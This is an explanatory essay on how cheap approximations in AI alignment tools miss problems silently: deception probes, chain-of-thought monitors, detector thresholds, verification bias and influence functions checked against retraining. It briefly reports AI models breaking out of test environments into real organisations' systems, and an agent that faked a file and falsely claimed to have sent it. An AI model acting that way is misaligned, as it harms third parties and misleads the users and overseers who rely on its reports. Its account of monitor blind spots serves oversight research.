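# Cheap approximations in AI alignment tools and what they miss

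## How a cheap measurement can miss without anyone noticing

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to find out when they do not. Much of the work is measurement. Researchers want to know which training documents gave a model some behaviour, which of its internal parts produce that behaviour, whether its reports to users are honest, and how often it breaks a rule. Almost nobody has the resources to answer most of these questions directly. For example, to learn exactly what one document contributed, a developer would have to train the model again without it. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) describes the full version of this test, in which a new model is trained for every training example, each time with a different example left out. This already took a lot of computation for the small statistical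 models of the 1970s.

Researchers use a *shortcut*, a procedure that takes fewer resources than the measurement it replaces. They can check the shortcut against that original measurement, called the *reference measurement*. Shortcuts make several kinds of mistakes. The hardest to deal with is the *silent miss*, a case the tool should have reported but did not, with nothing in its output to show the failure.

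### Inside a language model

A language model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the field's methods for non-experts. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and sends it through a stack of *layers*. Inside a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a small network then transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both add their results to the existing numbers, so each position carries what *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) calls a running sum. The list of numbers for one token at one layer is an *activation*. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token, appends it to the text and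 repeats the process.

A 5,000-token transcript in a 60-layer model produces 300,000 activations, each thousands of numbers long.

Reading an activation shows what information it contains, but researchers have to change it and watch the output to learn whether the model uses that information. The standard way to do this is *activation patching*, which replaces one activation with its value from a run on a different input and then runs the rest of the model again. Each component needs its own rerun, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted 2.7 billion neuron positions in *AtP* for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model.

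The lower-compute alternative uses *gradients*. A gradient is a slope that measures how fast the output would change if a number inside the model changed by a tiny amount. Many shortcuts use gradients because one backward pass through the model computes them for all its internal numbers.

Many current models also write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they act or answer. It is the easiest way to examine how a model reaches a decision because anyone can read it, but it does not always include everything that goes into the decision.

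### Misses, false alarms and doubts

In July 2026 the AI developer Anthropic reviewed old safety tests to see whether its Claude models had ever reached the open internet from test environments that should have been sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs and describes three incidents in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. The earliest was in April, and nobody at Anthropic noticed for about three months. Neither did the two victims it managed to contact.

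Anthropic's review relied on AI agents to search for relevant transcripts because there were so many and the company wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August, while assembling files for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. No alarm had flagged the set, so Anthropic might have missed the incident if it hadn't been assembling those files.

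Unlike a miss, a false alarm gets someone's attention. Kramár and colleagues build their method around this. They rank all components with a fast gradient estimate, then run real activation patching on the top-ranked ones, which weeds out any that the estimate overrated. A component wrongly ranked at the bottom gets no second measurement. People can also mishandle an alarm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. But a dismissed warning leaves a record, so someone can reopen it.

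Some tools also report which cases they could not settle. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to decide whether AI agents had misled their users under pressure. For the model GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge reached a firm verdict on 414 of 477 runs and found deception in 62. The paper lists the other 63 runs separately, as undecided or unavailable, so readers know which ones to check next. If the judge had labelled all 63 honest, any deception among them would have gone unnoticed.

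### Where the blind spots come from

Shortcuts save money mainly by using less of the evidence, replacing a complicated function with a simple one, or checking fewer cases. What a tool is likely to miss depends on which of these shortcuts it uses.

*AgentDecept* includes a *probe*, a small classifier trained on a model's activations and meant to detect false reports. It reads only layer 27, scores the tokens that the agent wrote, and keeps the highest score. It can't detect anything computed in later layers, and it detects what earlier layers computed only to the extent that layer 27 still carries it. The activations also come from a different model than the one that acted, because Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, whose internals they could read.

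A tool can also leave out a whole source of evidence, such as the chain of thought or the record of actions. In one *AgentDecept* task, a user asked an agent to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, but the label file was unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another wrote a text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent got the higher score for task completion. A reviewer who saw only the final report and that score would have preferred the dishonest run, because the evidence against it was in earlier tool output.

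The second kind of saving swaps a curve for a straight line. Write $M(a)$ for the model's output score as a function of one activation $a$, and $\delta$ for the change that a patch makes to it. Activation patching measures the real effect, $\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a)$. *Attribution patching* estimates it from the slope at the starting point:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

This works when $M$ is nearly straight between the two points, but it fails badly when the starting point lies on a flat stretch. Kramár and colleagues found this in attention, where the weight a head gives to a token follows an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) as one of its inputs varies. Suppose the input is 6 on one prompt and −6 on the other. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.002, but the curve's slope at 6 is only about 0.0025, so the straight-line estimate is a fall of 0.03. A component that caused this change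 would therefore look as if it barely mattered.

The tool can be made to warn of this error. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compute a correction from how strongly the function bends along the direction of the patch, then divide it by the estimate. If the ratio is far below 1, the estimate is probably sound. If it is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate. For the S-curve above, the ratio is about 6. Adding the correction once raises the predicted fall from 0.03 to only 0.21, still far from the true 0.996, so in this case the correction is more useful for detecting the error than for fixing it.

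Anthropic writes that before the summer of 2026 it generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the fact. Such a review could easily have missed the three incidents in the July figures, which came from six runs out of 141,006. Even if reviewers made no mistakes, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have contained none of the six about 96% of the time, and someone who read one run in ten would more likely than not have missed them all. A sample of 1,000 with no failures rules out only failures that occur more than about three times in a thousand, and these were roughly seventy times rarer than that.

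### Recall, false positives and AUROC

Many of these tools are detectors, which score each case and flag it when the score passes a threshold. *Recall* is the share of true cases that the detector flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so each is hard to interpret without the other.

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the *AUROC*, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) describes it as the probability that a random true case scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

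A detector can have an excellent AUROC and be useless in practice. Suppose every bad transcript scores above 97% of the harmless ones but below the remaining 3%. The AUROC is 0.97. But if reviewers can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of harmless transcripts, the threshold has to sit above every bad transcript, and recall is zero. This example is extreme, but needing a strict threshold is realistic. If 100 transcripts in 10,000 are bad, a 5% false positive rate yields 495 false alarms and at most 100 real ones. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) likewise argues that when anomalies are rare, only the region of low false positive rates matters, while the AUROC averages over the whole range.

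Real detectors show the gap too. The *AgentDecept* probe for false claims reached an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 deceptive and 295 other runs.

| False positive rate allowed (per harmless turn) | Deceptive runs flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37 of 37 | 100% |
| 2% | 21 of 37 | 56.8% |
| 1% | 7 of 37 | 18.9% |

The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from only 37 cases. The false positive rate also understates how often a harmless run triggers a false alarm, because it is measured per turn and the runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent across turns, a 1% rate per turn would produce at least one in about 15% of harmless runs of that length.

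Sometimes a detector misses most of its targets only because its threshold is too high. *REALIS* (2026) tested detectors for AI-generated images. One had an AUROC of 0.81 but a recall of 12% at its default threshold, because it scored nearly every image, real or generated, below that threshold.

### Checking only what the tool flags

Nobody can compute a tool's recall without knowing how many bad cases it missed. Suppose a company has 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 are bad. Its tool flags 60, and 50 of those are bad.

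| | Bad | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,890 | 9,940 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The reviewers read only the 60 flagged transcripts and find that 50 of them are bad, so the tool's *precision* is 83%, which is good. The tool also missed half of the bad transcripts, but the reviewers never learn this. They would have seen the same 60 transcripts, and calculated the same 83%, whether the tool had missed 5 bad transcripts or 500. Anyone who tried to calculate recall from these 60 transcripts alone would get 50 out of 50.

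The problem can get worse over time. The only mistakes reviewers see are the ten false alarms, so they will ask the engineers to fix those. The easy fix is to raise the threshold, which reduces false alarms but may well increase the number of real cases that the tool misses and reviewers never see.

Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*, a term that goes back to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives the PSA blood test for prostate cancer as the typical case. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above some level, so they know little about cancers in the men below it. The paper works through an invented example with 500 patients who have a scan. Of 100 abnormal scans, 75 lead to a biopsy, and 50 of the biopsies find disease. Of 400 normal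 scans, 40 lead to a biopsy, and 5 find disease. Counting only the patients with biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, a recall of 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy, so the 5 missed cases represent about 50 in the whole group. Three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans had one, so the 50 detected cases represent about 67. The corrected recall is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

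De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues explain in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that precision escapes the bias as long as the decision to check a case depends only on the test result. The reviewers' 83% is therefore correct, but precision is not what a safety team most needs to know.

The mistake is easy to make, even for people trained to avoid it. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found verification bias in 54% of them. AI researchers have less excuse than doctors, because a biopsy hurts a healthy patient while reading an unflagged transcript only takes time. Some teams do read unflagged transcripts. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a human checked flagged, unflagged and borderline cases, and the recall estimate weights each group by its true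 size.

### What the reference is worth

All this assumes that someone can tell which transcripts are bad. The references researchers use to decide this vary widely in reliability.

The most reliable known answers are the ones researchers build in themselves. Cronin and Vickers simulated 5,000 patients and a test whose AUROC they had fixed at 0.750. When only 10% of patients got the definitive check, the standard correction for verification bias gave estimates that mostly fell between 0.577 and 0.860. With real patients, they would have had one estimate and no way to tell how far off it was. AI researchers can do the same by planting a fault in a model. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was rewarded, so anyone who tests a detector on that model knows beforehand that its training was bad. It is usually unknown whether planted faults resemble the ones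 that arise by accident.

Other reference measurements come from interventions, in which researchers change something and observe the result. Examples include retraining a model without a document and activation patching. One of Anthropic's incidents shows what an intervention can add to reading a transcript. Claude Mythos 5 had written many times in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic attributed the attack to that belief. Its researchers later reran the model from points within the transcript, after editing the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's own statements. Interventions also have limits. The result of a patch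 depends on which other input supplies the replacement, and Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that even the random seed of a training run can significantly change how much one example appears to matter.

The weakest references, such as a larger AI judge or a human label, simply take more compute or human effort than the shortcut. The recall figures for the *AgentDecept* probe measure agreement with an AI judge that voted three times on each run, so any lie the judge missed counts as an honest report. Human labels can support such a tool without proving it right. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), a person and an AI monitor read the same 120 chains of thought and disagreed on 14. Most of these were ambiguous cases in which the model had mentioned a hint and then perhaps decided on the merits, so it is hard to say that either reader was wrong.

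In other cases, the human reviewer may be the one who misses errors. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI systems that write up doctors' appointments, cites a comparison in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of the notes and an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4%. The comparison comes from a vendor, and we can't tell from the two percentages whether the clinicians overlooked errors or the software invented some. But if the clinicians' reviews had served as the reference, at least about three quarters of the notes the software flagged would have counted as false positives.

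## Tracing behaviour to training data through a single layer

Developers could find out which training documents caused a behaviour by retraining the model without each one, but this usually takes too much compute. An *influence function* instead estimates how a model's output would change if one training example had counted for slightly more or less. The idea comes from the statistics of linear regression, and Koh and Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017.

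### The formula

The estimate uses the *loss*, a number that measures how badly a model predicts a given text. Training adjusts the model's *parameters*, the numbers that stay fixed once training ends, to lower the loss on the training data. Write $\ell$ for the loss, $x$ for a training example and $q$ for the query, which is the output that researchers want to explain. The influence of $x$ on $q$ is

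$$I(x,q) = \nabla\ell(q)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla\ell(x)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The training gradient $\nabla\ell(x)$ gives the slope of the loss on $x$ for each parameter, so it shows which way extra training on $x$ would push the model. $H$, the Hessian, is a matrix of second derivatives that measures how sharply the total training loss curves as the parameters move. Multiplying by its inverse turns the push into a movement, which is large where the loss is nearly flat and small where it curves steeply. The query gradient $\nabla\ell(q)$ then converts that movement into a change in the loss on the query. A positive score means that more weight on $x$ would make the output $q$ more likely, and a negative score means the opposite. (Some papers put a minus sign in front, which swaps the two.)

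*Concept Influence* (2026) replaces the loss on a query text with any measure of behaviour that varies smoothly with the parameters, so in principle a researcher could ask which training examples made a model more inclined to flatter.

For a model with a billion parameters, $H$ has $10^{18}$ entries, and nobody can store it, let alone invert it. Some methods approximate the curvature. TracIn leaves it out and compares the two gradients directly, at several checkpoints $c$ (copies of the model saved during training), weighting each by the learning rate $\eta_c$, the size of the training steps at that point:

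$$\text{TracIn}(x,q) = \sum_c \eta_c \, \nabla\ell_c(q)^\top \nabla\ell_c(x)$$

The cosine score divides the dot product of two gradients by the lengths of both. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) explains that this stops long answers from dominating the ranking just because their gradients are large. DataInf keeps some information about curvature. It inverts a simple matrix for each training example and averages the results, whereas the exact method averages the matrices first and then inverts the very large matrix that results. Changing the order introduces an error, which is smaller when there are fewer parameters.

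### Keeping one layer

Each of these products multiplies matching entries of two long lists and adds up the results. A TracIn score is therefore a sum of separate scores, one for each layer. The same is true of the influence function if the method ignores curvature that links one layer to another. To save memory, a researcher can compute the scores for only some layers.

Most people lack the memory to store a full gradient for every training example. A single gradient for a model with a billion parameters takes more than 4 GB, according to *Select or Project?* (Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026). *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers usually keep only the last layer, often without saying so. This also saves time. In the paper's small text classifier, computing the influence of one example on another took about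 5,000 times as long with the second layer, which had 6,400 parameters, as with the last layer, which had 440.

Suppose a model has three layers, and two training examples get these scores for some query:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| Example B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

A ranks first by a wide margin when the scores are summed over all layers, but B ranks first when only the last layer, layer 3, is used. A developer who computes only layer 3 and reads from the top of the list will read B and may never get to A. They wouldn't notice the miss, because the layer 3 scores give no indication of the 2.0 in layer 2.

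### The case for the first layer

Yeh and colleagues argued that the last layer is an especially poor one to keep. By that stage the model has reduced its input to a few features that many examples share, so examples with little in common still push on the same weights. Many of these pushes are large and opposed. They cancel out, and the weights hardly move, but each example still gets a large score. The paper measures this *cancellation effect* for a set of weights $W$ with a ratio:

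$$C(W) = \frac{\sum_c \sum_x \eta_c \, \lVert \nabla_W \ell_c(x) \rVert}{\sum_c \lVert W_{c+1} - W_c \rVert}$$

The numerator is the total size of all the individual pushes, and the denominator is the total distance the weights moved between checkpoints. A high ratio means that most of the pushing cancelled out. The clearest case was the bias terms, which a layer adds to its output whatever the input is. In a small news classifier, 102 bias terms received slightly more total push than the other 21,120 weights (not counting the word table described below), but moved only about a sixth as far.

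In the same classifier, the ratio was 1,863 for the first layer and 2,966 for the last. Yeh and colleagues then removed the training examples ranked as most helpful to a prediction according to each layer, and retrained. Removing the examples identified using the first layer lowered the correct label's score by 0.077 on average, compared with 0.016 for the last layer and 0.065 for all layers combined.

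The first layer of a language model is a table with one list of numbers for each word or token, but its gradients also reflect context because they pass back through every later layer. For example, the gradients for the word "not" had a similarity of 0.34 between two sentences that used it as a negation, but −0.05 between one of those sentences and a sentence containing "not only".

For each of 40 comments that a toxic-comment classifier had misclassified, the researchers removed the 50 training examples that seemed to push the model most strongly away from the right answer, then retrained it. Choosing those examples by first-layer scores fixed the mistake 73% of the time. Choosing them by last-layer influence functions fixed it 33% of the time, compared with 30% when the model was retrained with nothing removed. The last-layer rankings also changed little from one test comment to another.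 One training comment was among the 20 most helpful or the 20 most harmful examples for 39 of 40 test comments.

All these models were classifiers, and the paper left models that generate text to later work.

### Planted errors in four models

Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested the claim on larger models. They took eight datasets from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and flipped 20% of the training labels so they knew which examples were mislabelled. They trained RoBERTa-Large, Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B on the corrupted data and scored every training example by its average influence on up to 500 validation examples. Then they removed the 30% with the worst scores, retrained, and measured accuracy on fresh test examples. They did this separately for the word table, four groups of attention layers and the output layer,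 with ten random seeds each.

The output layer was generally the worst choice. On Mistral 7B, the best layers beat the worst by 10 to 15%. The first layer was rarely the best, though it was for TracIn on RoBERTa, the smallest model. On Qwen and Mistral, the early and middle attention layers usually did better. For DataInf on RoBERTa, the last quarter of the attention layers did best, and the output layer beat the early attention layers.

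The word table had the lowest cancellation ratio, as Yeh and colleagues would expect, at 3.5 on Mistral against 15.6 to 20.5 for the other parts. But across three of the models, a layer group's cancellation barely predicted the accuracy after filtering, with correlations between −0.3 and 0.3.

Cancellation can even help tell training examples apart. Suppose a mislabelled example pushes some weight by +1 and a correct example pushes it by −1. The pushes cancel completely, so the ratio is infinite. But because the pushes have opposite signs, a query that pushes the weight by −1 will give the two examples opposite scores. Vitel and Chhabra prove more generally that adding weights with high cancellation improves the separation for at least one validation example, though they acknowledge that it can make the separation worse for others.

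Vitel and Chhabra's results show that a low cancellation ratio is a poor reason to choose a layer for cleaning data, but they don't overturn the earlier results. Yeh and colleagues measured effects on single predictions. Vitel and Chhabra measured overall accuracy after cleaning a dataset, and they computed the ratio at a single checkpoint because following every example through training would have taken too much computation.

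On Llama-3.2 1B, the choice of layer also made a large difference, but even the best configurations in the main comparison did no better overall than removing 30% of the examples at random. The filter removed many mislabelled examples but kept others because their scores placed them among the most helpful. On QQP, a dataset of paired questions, accuracy was 80.2% with random removal and 77.5% with DataInf on layers 4 to 7. Without the random baseline, a developer would have had no reason to suspect that the filter was doing harm.

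### Averages and votes

Averaging caused part of the problem with the last layer. If layer 3 in the toy example had much larger gradients, so that its scores were a hundred times bigger, A's total would be 12.3 and B's would be 50.3. The full sum would then rank B first too, although A would still lead in two of the three layers. A few validation examples with huge gradients can distort an average in the same way, even within a single layer.

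Vitel and Chhabra tried voting instead. For each validation example, they ranked the training examples separately at each layer, giving $k$ votes to the worst, $k-1$ to the next worst and so on down to zero. The filter removes the training examples with the most votes. Votes depend only on rank, so no single large score can decide the outcome. The table shows Mistral's accuracy on two datasets where voting made a big difference. In QNLI, the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, and in SST-2, it judges whether a film review is positive.

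| Examples removed (30% of the training set) | QNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.9% | 80.8% |
| TracIn, output layer, averaged | 71.0% | 74.1% |
| TracIn, all layers, averaged | 72.1% | 73.9% |
| TracIn, layers 0 to 7, averaged | 80.4% | 82.0% |
| TracIn, output layer, votes | 83.8% | 90.3% |
| TracIn, all layers, votes | 84.4% | 90.7% |
| All planted errors, plus some correct examples | 87.1% | 93.8% |

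In the overall ranking for Mistral, voting moved TracIn on the output layer from 12th to joint first. On RoBERTa it rose from 10th to 2nd. The gradients came from the same layer as before, so they already contained the useful information, and averaging had hidden it. Some of the improvement may have come from skipping validation examples that the model had got wrong, which the voting method also did. Voting made the cosine score worse on Mistral, and on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, it raised the output layer's result only from 75.3% to 75.4%, still below the 77.9% for random removal.

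The table also shows a problem with treating the full sum as the truth, as the toy example did at first. Averaged over all layers, TracIn came 14th on Mistral, behind both the output layer alone and random removal, and on Llama it had the lowest win rate of any configuration. Its accuracy on Mistral was within about one percentage point of the output layer's on all eight datasets, which suggests that the output layer's large scores dominated the result. Using more layers takes more compute but adds little if one layer dominates. The approximations here therefore have to be checked against retraining, not the full sum.

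On Llama, cosine scores from one small set of weights in layer 8 or layer 9 did later beat random removal when they were combined by voting, though still not when they were averaged. But Vitel and Chhabra chose the weights whose scores had identified the most planted errors. A developer with real data doesn't know where the errors are, so can't choose weights this way.

### A cheap check on a cheap score

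Retraining for every combination of model, layer and method takes a lot of compute, so the paper also proposes a substitute that needs no retraining. This *noise detection rate* is the share of the planted errors that end up in the 30% of examples marked for removal.

The share of known errors that a filter catches is an imperfect substitute for retraining. Under averaging, its correlation with the final accuracy was mostly between 0.5 and 0.7. With voting, the correlation reached 0.8 or 0.9 for most methods on Mistral, but never exceeded 0.6 on Llama. A correlation of 0.6 is enough to discard hopeless configurations, but not to choose between two good ones. One likely reason the correlation isn't higher is that the rate ignores which correct examples the filter removes along with the errors, and the model may need some of those. The rate also requires known errors, so developers can use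 it to compare tools on a test bed, but not to measure how well a tool worked on an ordinary dataset.

### Models that write text

A language model writes hundreds of tokens rather than choosing one label as a classifier does, so the same layers may not be informative. Vitel and Chhabra ran a smaller test with Qwen and Mistral on grammar and maths instructions, checking whether training examples of the same type as the query got the highest scores. The best results were generally around layers 20 to 24. The early layers did poorly, and results usually dropped off in the last few.

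Hinterleitner and colleagues found nearly the reverse. They paraphrased 988 training examples from a 1.2-billion-parameter model with public training data, then checked whether each paraphrase's gradient was closer to the original's than to those of four similar examples. Gradients from the whole model passed this test 99.3% of the time. In a harder version, the model wrote its own answer to the paraphrased prompt, and accuracy fell to 21.8%, compared with 20% for guessing. The first and last layers did best on the harder version, and the middle layers did worst. A small set of weight matrices, chosen one at a time, reached about 36%, but the researchers chose them for their accuracy on this same task, which probably inflated the result.

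That experiment involved no retraining. The paper presents retrieval as a minimum requirement, since a method that can't find the original of a paraphrase is unlikely to rank influence correctly. This argument is convincing for the paraphrases but less so for the new answers, because a model's own answer may depend more on its other training data than on the one example the test counts as correct.

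Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, used gradients to pick the most useful 5% of a pool of instruction data for LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen3-4B, then trained each model on its selection and tested it on five benchmarks. For each benchmark they used gradients from only one layer, choosing the one whose gradients were large and changed little when they reworded the validation questions. This layer was always in the middle region, between layers 12 and 16 of 32 in LLaMA-2 and 18 and 23 of 36 in Qwen3. On average, the single layer beat a standard method that uses all layers by about 0.8 percentage points on LLaMA-2 and 0.3 on Qwen3. These margins are small, but averaging in two or four more layers added at most 0.2 points, so there is little sign that the single layer missed much.

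The whole single-layer pipeline took 21.4 GPU hours, compared with 74.1 for the standard method, which uses all layers. Most of that saving came from using one checkpoint instead of four. Computing the gradients for each checkpoint took 17.5 hours with all layers and 20 hours with one.

The all-layer scores were also sensitive to phrasing that should have made no difference. When Gu and colleagues changed only the wording of the instructions in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the standard method's selections for LLaMA-2 before and after the change overlapped by just 23%. Keeping one layer raised that model's average overlap across the five benchmarks from 48% to 56%, so even the better ranking depended heavily on phrasing.

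*Under the Influence* (2026) warns that a training example can score highly because it shares a feature with the query that merely tends to occur alongside the behaviour being traced. If a model gives dangerous advice in a chatty tone, many of the top-ranked documents may be there only because they are chatty.

Vitel and Chhabra cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which influence methods did poorly at finding harmful training data and backdoors (hidden triggers planted through the training data). That study averaged over all layers, and Vitel and Chhabra suggest that choosing and combining layers better could improve such results. They may be right, but their main evidence comes from flipped labels. A flipped label contradicts the correct examples around it, and influence methods can detect that conflict in the gradients, whereas a harmful document may not contradict anything else in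 the training data.

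## Influence estimates checked against retraining

On a small model, researchers can afford to retrain without some of the data and see whether the influence scores predicted the result.

### Removing one example, or many at once

In *leave-one-out retraining*, a researcher trains a model on the full dataset $D$ and records its loss on a query $q$. They then remove one example $x$, train again in the same way and record the new loss. The effect of $x$ is the difference:

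$$\text{LOO}(x,q) = \ell_q(D \setminus \{x\}) - \ell_q(D)$$

A positive value means that $x$ helped the model produce $q$. Measuring this for every example in a dataset of 10,000 takes 10,001 training runs, and most of the differences are tiny.

The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) takes fewer runs because each run leaves out many examples:

1. The researcher draws random subsets of the training data, often several hundred, and trains a new model on each.
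2. They measure each new model's loss on the query.
3. They predict how much each loss should have risen by adding up the influence scores of all the examples that the subset left out.
4. They compute the rank correlation between the predicted and measured losses, then average it over many queries.

A method that puts all the retrained models in the right order scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. If the predicted order of four models is 1, 2, 3, 4 and the true order is 1, 3, 2, 4, the correlation is 0.8. Only the order counts, so a method that overestimates every effect tenfold can still get a perfect score. Step 3 assumes that the effect of removing a group is the sum of the effects of removing its members.

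Even the LDS takes hundreds of training runs. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for influence methods, describes that as infeasible for larger language models.

### What each method leaves out

*Gradient similarity* is the cheapest method. Like TracIn, it compares gradients without any correction for curvature, but it usually reads only the final checkpoint.

*TrackStar* adds a rough estimate of curvature. It first compresses each gradient into a much smaller number of random combinations of its entries, then estimates the curvature from how these combinations vary together across examples. Compression makes it possible to store gradients for very large datasets but loses detail.

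*EK-FAC* can work with full gradients. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the exact curvature matrix would have a trillion entries. EK-FAC approximates it with two matrices of a million entries each, one computed from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. It then adjusts the amount of curvature in each direction, which K-FAC does not do. EK-FAC still ignores curvature that links different layers.

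Gradient similarity, TrackStar and EK-FAC use a single checkpoint, so they can't capture how an example seen early in training changes what the model learns from later ones. *SOURCE* approximates this effect by dividing the training run into a few segments, treating the gradients and curvature as constant within each, and tracing how a small early change would carry through to the end of training.

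*MAGIC*, which Ilyas and Engstrom introduced in *MAGIC* (2025), follows every step of training. Give each training example a weight $w_i$, normally 1. The loss on the query, $f_q(w)$, then depends on the weights through the whole training run. MAGIC differentiates backwards through that run, which gives the slope for every weight at once. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) calls this list of slopes the *metagradient*. One metagradient per query is enough to predict the effect of removing any set of examples $R$:

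$$f_q(\text{without } R) \approx f_q(\text{all data}) - \sum_{i \in R} \frac{\partial f_q}{\partial w_i}$$

The slopes are exact, apart from rounding. The estimate is still a straight-line approximation, because removing an example takes its weight from 1 to 0 and the slope only describes the effect of the first small change in weight.

MAGIC and SOURCE need checkpoints saved during training. For most open models, only the final weights are available, so outsiders can use these methods only on fine-tuning they do themselves.

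### Two references, two verdicts

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) describe *Bergson*, a software library from the research group EleutherAI. They fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times, and computed the LDS over 50 queries.

In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the same software against a different reference. They trained GPT-2 on 512 short Wikipedia passages, then replayed the run 50 times from the same starting weights, each time removing a different passage from its batch. This is *trajectory-specific* leave-one-out, because the rest of the run stays the same. For each of 64 queries, they compared the ranking of the 50 removed passages by estimated influence with their ranking by measured effect.

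| Method | LDS over 400 retrained models | Chance of ordering two retrained models correctly | Correlation with 50 single removals | Time for 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | 0.184 | 56% | 0.523 | 34 s |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | 59% | 0.681 | 171 s |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | 63% | 0.773 | 846 s |
| MAGIC | 0.983 | 94% | 0.833 | 1,265 s |

The first two columns of figures come from the Bergson test, and the last two from the test with single removals. The percentages are converted from the LDS, assuming that predicted and measured losses both follow a bell curve.

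EK-FAC is only slightly better than chance, as measured by the LDS, at predicting which of two retrained models will do worse on a query, and MAGIC is well worth the extra computing time. On single removals, however, EK-FAC achieves most of MAGIC's performance in about a seventh of the time. Liu and colleagues' version of EK-FAC took only 17 seconds and scored 0.664.

MAGIC did worse on the single-removal test, so that test isn't simply easier. The length of the run is a more likely explanation. Liu and colleagues' run had only 16 updates with a small learning rate, so the model can't have changed much, and its gradients at the end were probably close to those along the way. A method that uses only the final checkpoint would then miss little. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that learning rate and run length determine much of the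 error in a related family of methods. But the two tests differ in several other ways, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

EK-FAC also did worse on larger models in the single-removal test. Its correlation was about 0.43 on Qwen2.5-1.5B and at most 0.40 on OLMo-3-7B. MAGIC ran out of memory on both, even with a 183 GB GPU. SOURCE took nearly eight hours on the Qwen model and had a correlation of only 0.275, so a method that accounts for more of the training run doesn't always give better scores.

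One way to make MAGIC fit is to train only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Quirke and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on text related to biological hazards. They retrained it without the 10% of tokens that MAGIC had scored as most useful for a biosecurity test. Loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed 10% of tokens at random.

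### Where the near-exact method breaks down

These tests used fine-tuning runs. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on models trained from scratch on arithmetic. The smaller model, with 86 million parameters, trained for 30,518 steps. The metagradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5% with each step backwards through training, which compounds to a factor of more than $10^{50}$ over the whole run. As a result, 44.7% of the scores were not finite numbers.

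A developer would notice that failure, but the obvious fix led to one that is harder to see. Lee and colleagues capped the size of the metagradient, which gave every block of text an ordinary-looking score. The problem showed up only in the comparison with retraining, where the LDS was 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another, neither clearly better than chance.

MAGIC was accurate over short stretches of training. On a 152-million-parameter model, the median LDS was at least 0.99 in three 100-step windows and at least 0.86 in the fourth. A simple gradient comparison scored close to zero on the same retrained models. When Lee and colleagues extended a window on the smaller model to 400 steps, the LDS fell to −0.08, although the batch size changed too. MAGIC's accuracy on a short fine-tuning run is therefore weak evidence that it would be accurate on a full training run.

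### The question that influence functions answer

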